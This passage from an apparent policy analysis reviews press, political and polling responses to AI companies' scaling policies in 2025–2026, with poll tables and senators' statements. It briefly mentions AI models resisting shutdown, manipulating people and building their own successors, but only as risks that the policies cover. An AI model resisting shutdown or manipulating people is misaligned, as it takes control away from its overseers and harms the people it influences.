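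Reporters had less reason to mention a policy in November, because Anthropic's policy did not require the measures the company took. Amodei called them "voluntary and unilateral", and Lotz accordingly wrote of "voluntary safety practices". TechCrunch linked the delay to Amodei's call for laws in a headline that appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

Nolan and Lotz both explained the danger of AI that builds its own successors, but neither reported that Anthropic had declared 20 days earlier that its threshold for accelerating AI research had been met. Zinner had already covered the finding in a newsletter on November 12. The omission was important because Nolan's and Lotz's readers would not have learned that Anthropic had a written policy on this danger, or that the policy allowed the company to continue.

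In both August and November, reporters described events the way the company did. Axios cited OpenAI's framework, as the company had, and the press repeated Amodei's description of his measures as voluntary. Such coverage shows how companies explain their decisions, but it is weak independent evidence that a policy caused those decisions.

### Google DeepMind's quieter revisions

Google DeepMind's revisions may attract less criticism than its rivals', but the evidence is thin. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* covered version 3.0 in September 2025 in a short, neutral story that quoted no critics. Axios described the policy as "a key AI safety document", treating it as a statement of intent. Five months earlier, *Fortune* drew on eight outsiders for its story about OpenAI.

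The difference may reflect the outlets more than the companies, because the Axios story on Astra did not quote an outside critic either. One article cannot show how much coverage Google received in total.

There are still reasons to expect a milder response to Google's version 3.1. Google was adding harmful manipulation to its framework, whereas OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own, so critics could not accuse Google of dropping that risk. Google also published version 3.1 without a press release, so reporters were less likely to notice it. It had made fewer firm promises than Anthropic, so it had fewer to withdraw.

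Companies that get a milder response do not always deserve it. When Axios asked what Google was doing to limit the danger of manipulation, a representative said the company was tracking it and had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. Tests measure a danger but do not reduce it, and Axios did not pursue the point in its story. Google did face public criticism over the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the press and campaigners find a missing document easier to criticise than a revised one.

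### Politicians: a model, a substitute or a warning

The policies received their strongest endorsement in 2025, when California and New York legislators passed laws based on them. Massachusetts lawmakers have since considered their own rules on catastrophic risk, reporting and whistleblowers, according to MassINC (2026).

Laws modelled on company policies can also share their gaps. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with a draft of the EU's Code of Practice because it no longer required developers to test for disinformation and threats to democracy, only to consider doing so. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework the same month, though the members were objecting only to the Code.

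The Trump administration has used voluntary measures instead of law. On September 29, 2026, after a lunch at the White House, President Trump announced that the AI industry would police itself on safety. Industry executives agreed to outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls in place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). METR had never intended scaling policies to replace regulation.

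In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not Google, to demand a pause, and quoted their own safety pledges to support his demand (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). "Safety pledges" is a broader term than scaling policies, so the letter is not necessarily a judgment on any policy's text.

When Amodei called for slower development in September, lawmakers replied that slowing down was not enough. Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes* (2026) reported that they wanted liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

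The demands grew more urgent in late November, after Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, collected responses from four senators:

- Mark Kelly compared AI to nuclear weapons and asked for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now".
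- Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year.
- Chris Van Hollen said that "inaction is not an option" and that Congress must step up.
- Sanders asked Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately.

None of the four statements Mills quotes mentions a scaling policy. They refer to alarm among employees or to the risks in general, even though Anthropic had declared its most serious remaining threshold met two weeks before the senators spoke. The company had once hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give governments a reason to act. The senators clearly think the companies' voluntary efforts are inadequate, but they did not claim that a company had broken its policy.

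David Sacks, an opponent of regulation who used to run AI and cryptocurrency policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules to keep out competitors. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on reactions to the November announcements, reports his argument. Anthropic's model legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 computing operations. Sacks put today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times that figure, and pointed out that California and New York set the threshold at 10^26.

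The definition also counts later training, so Sacks argued that a startup adapting an existing open model might have to write a safety framework, pay for audits and admit embedded evaluators. Large companies can absorb these costs more easily. Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or mainly on frontier companies. A law's effect on small firms also depends on its exemptions, such as California's for developers below a revenue threshold.

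### What the polls asked

Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent trusted them "not so much" or not at all. In Anthropic's own survey in June 2026, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

The Quinnipiac poll and two surveys from June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), found much higher support for mandatory rules. The table paraphrases the questions except for words in quotation marks. Some answers do not add up to 100 percent because of rounding.

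| Poll | Dates and sample, 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27; 1,202 adults; margin of error 3.5 points | How much trust do you have in the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%; some 21%; not so much 29%; none at all 45% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%; oppose 9% |
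| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11; 1,007 likely voters; 4.2 points | Should government or companies lead on safety standards? | Government 62%; companies 24%; not sure 14% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | Required 65%; voluntary 22%; not sure 13% |
| Verasight | June 18–19; 1,690 adults; 2.8 points | Should the most powerful systems have to pass through independent review before deployment? | Support 89%; oppose 12% |
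| Verasight | Same | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%; Anthropic 14%; not familiar enough 56% |
| Verasight | Same | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%; AI companies 15%; not sure 35% |

The highest figures probably overstate how settled people's views are. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) calls support for independent review "near-consensus", but the question offered only degrees of support and opposition. When Verasight let people say they were unsure or did not know enough, between a third and more than half did.

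Poll answers also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 63 percent of respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred the ban to mandatory standards. In every comparison that included mandatory rules, more respondents chose them than the alternative. Support was weaker among voters aged 18 to 34 than among older voters, with 50 percent of the younger group preferring required review to voluntary review. The institute recruited respondents through online panels that anyone can join, and most of its policy questions included the strongest objection to each option.

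In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This if-then rule is close to the idea behind scaling policies, though the people who agreed with it may have wanted a law rather than a company promise. The result also comes from an agree-or-disagree question, which tends to produce more agreement than a choice between two policies.

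The AP-NORC poll, which the Associated Press runs with a research centre at the University of Chicago, had similar results. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on October 8 that 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. In Massachusetts, MassINC found that 75 percent of voters supported a proposed package of state AI rules and 13 percent opposed it. MassINC's summary names Anthropic in its title, so the company may have been involved in the survey.

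People who want government rules do not necessarily trust the government to write or enforce them. Only 30 percent of respondents in the Verasight survey trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge a model's safety. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in a February survey that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

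None of Verasight's 17 questions names a scaling policy, and none of the other results here concerns one. The nearest is a Verasight question about the motives behind regulations that AI companies have proposed:

- 43 percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies.
- 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.
- 15 percent thought both motives counted equally.
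- 33 percent were unsure.

But a proposed law is different from a policy that a company writes for itself, and people may distrust AI executives whether they have read the Responsible Scaling Policy closely or never heard of it. These polls therefore can't be used to estimate how many people know of the policies, or whether the revisions have changed anyone's opinion of a company.

### Replies to the November announcements

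Hours after Amodei published his essay on November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, though the limit could rise as safety improves. The second would require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each new threshold. That requirement resembles the original idea of a scaling policy, but it would bind every company.

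InfoQ reported that social media replies to both men were mostly hostile. Its headline comes from a user who hoped Google would crush them. Others dismissed the announcements as safety theatre, predicted that research would continue in private, or compared Anthropic to someone who walks through a gate and locks it behind him. One reply to Altman complained that OpenAI's safeguards were already excessive. A few were more sympathetic, including one that compared a waiting period for new models to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

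These replies are anecdotal, since people who answer an executive's post are not a representative sample of the public, and InfoQ picked examples for a story about the backlash. The complaint about excessive safeguards is far from the majority view in the Quinnipiac poll, where 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until they could evaluate its safety and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

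Some opposition came from the other direction. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Nolan reported, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself. Like the online critics, they objected to the company's conduct and plans rather than to a particular clause of its policy.
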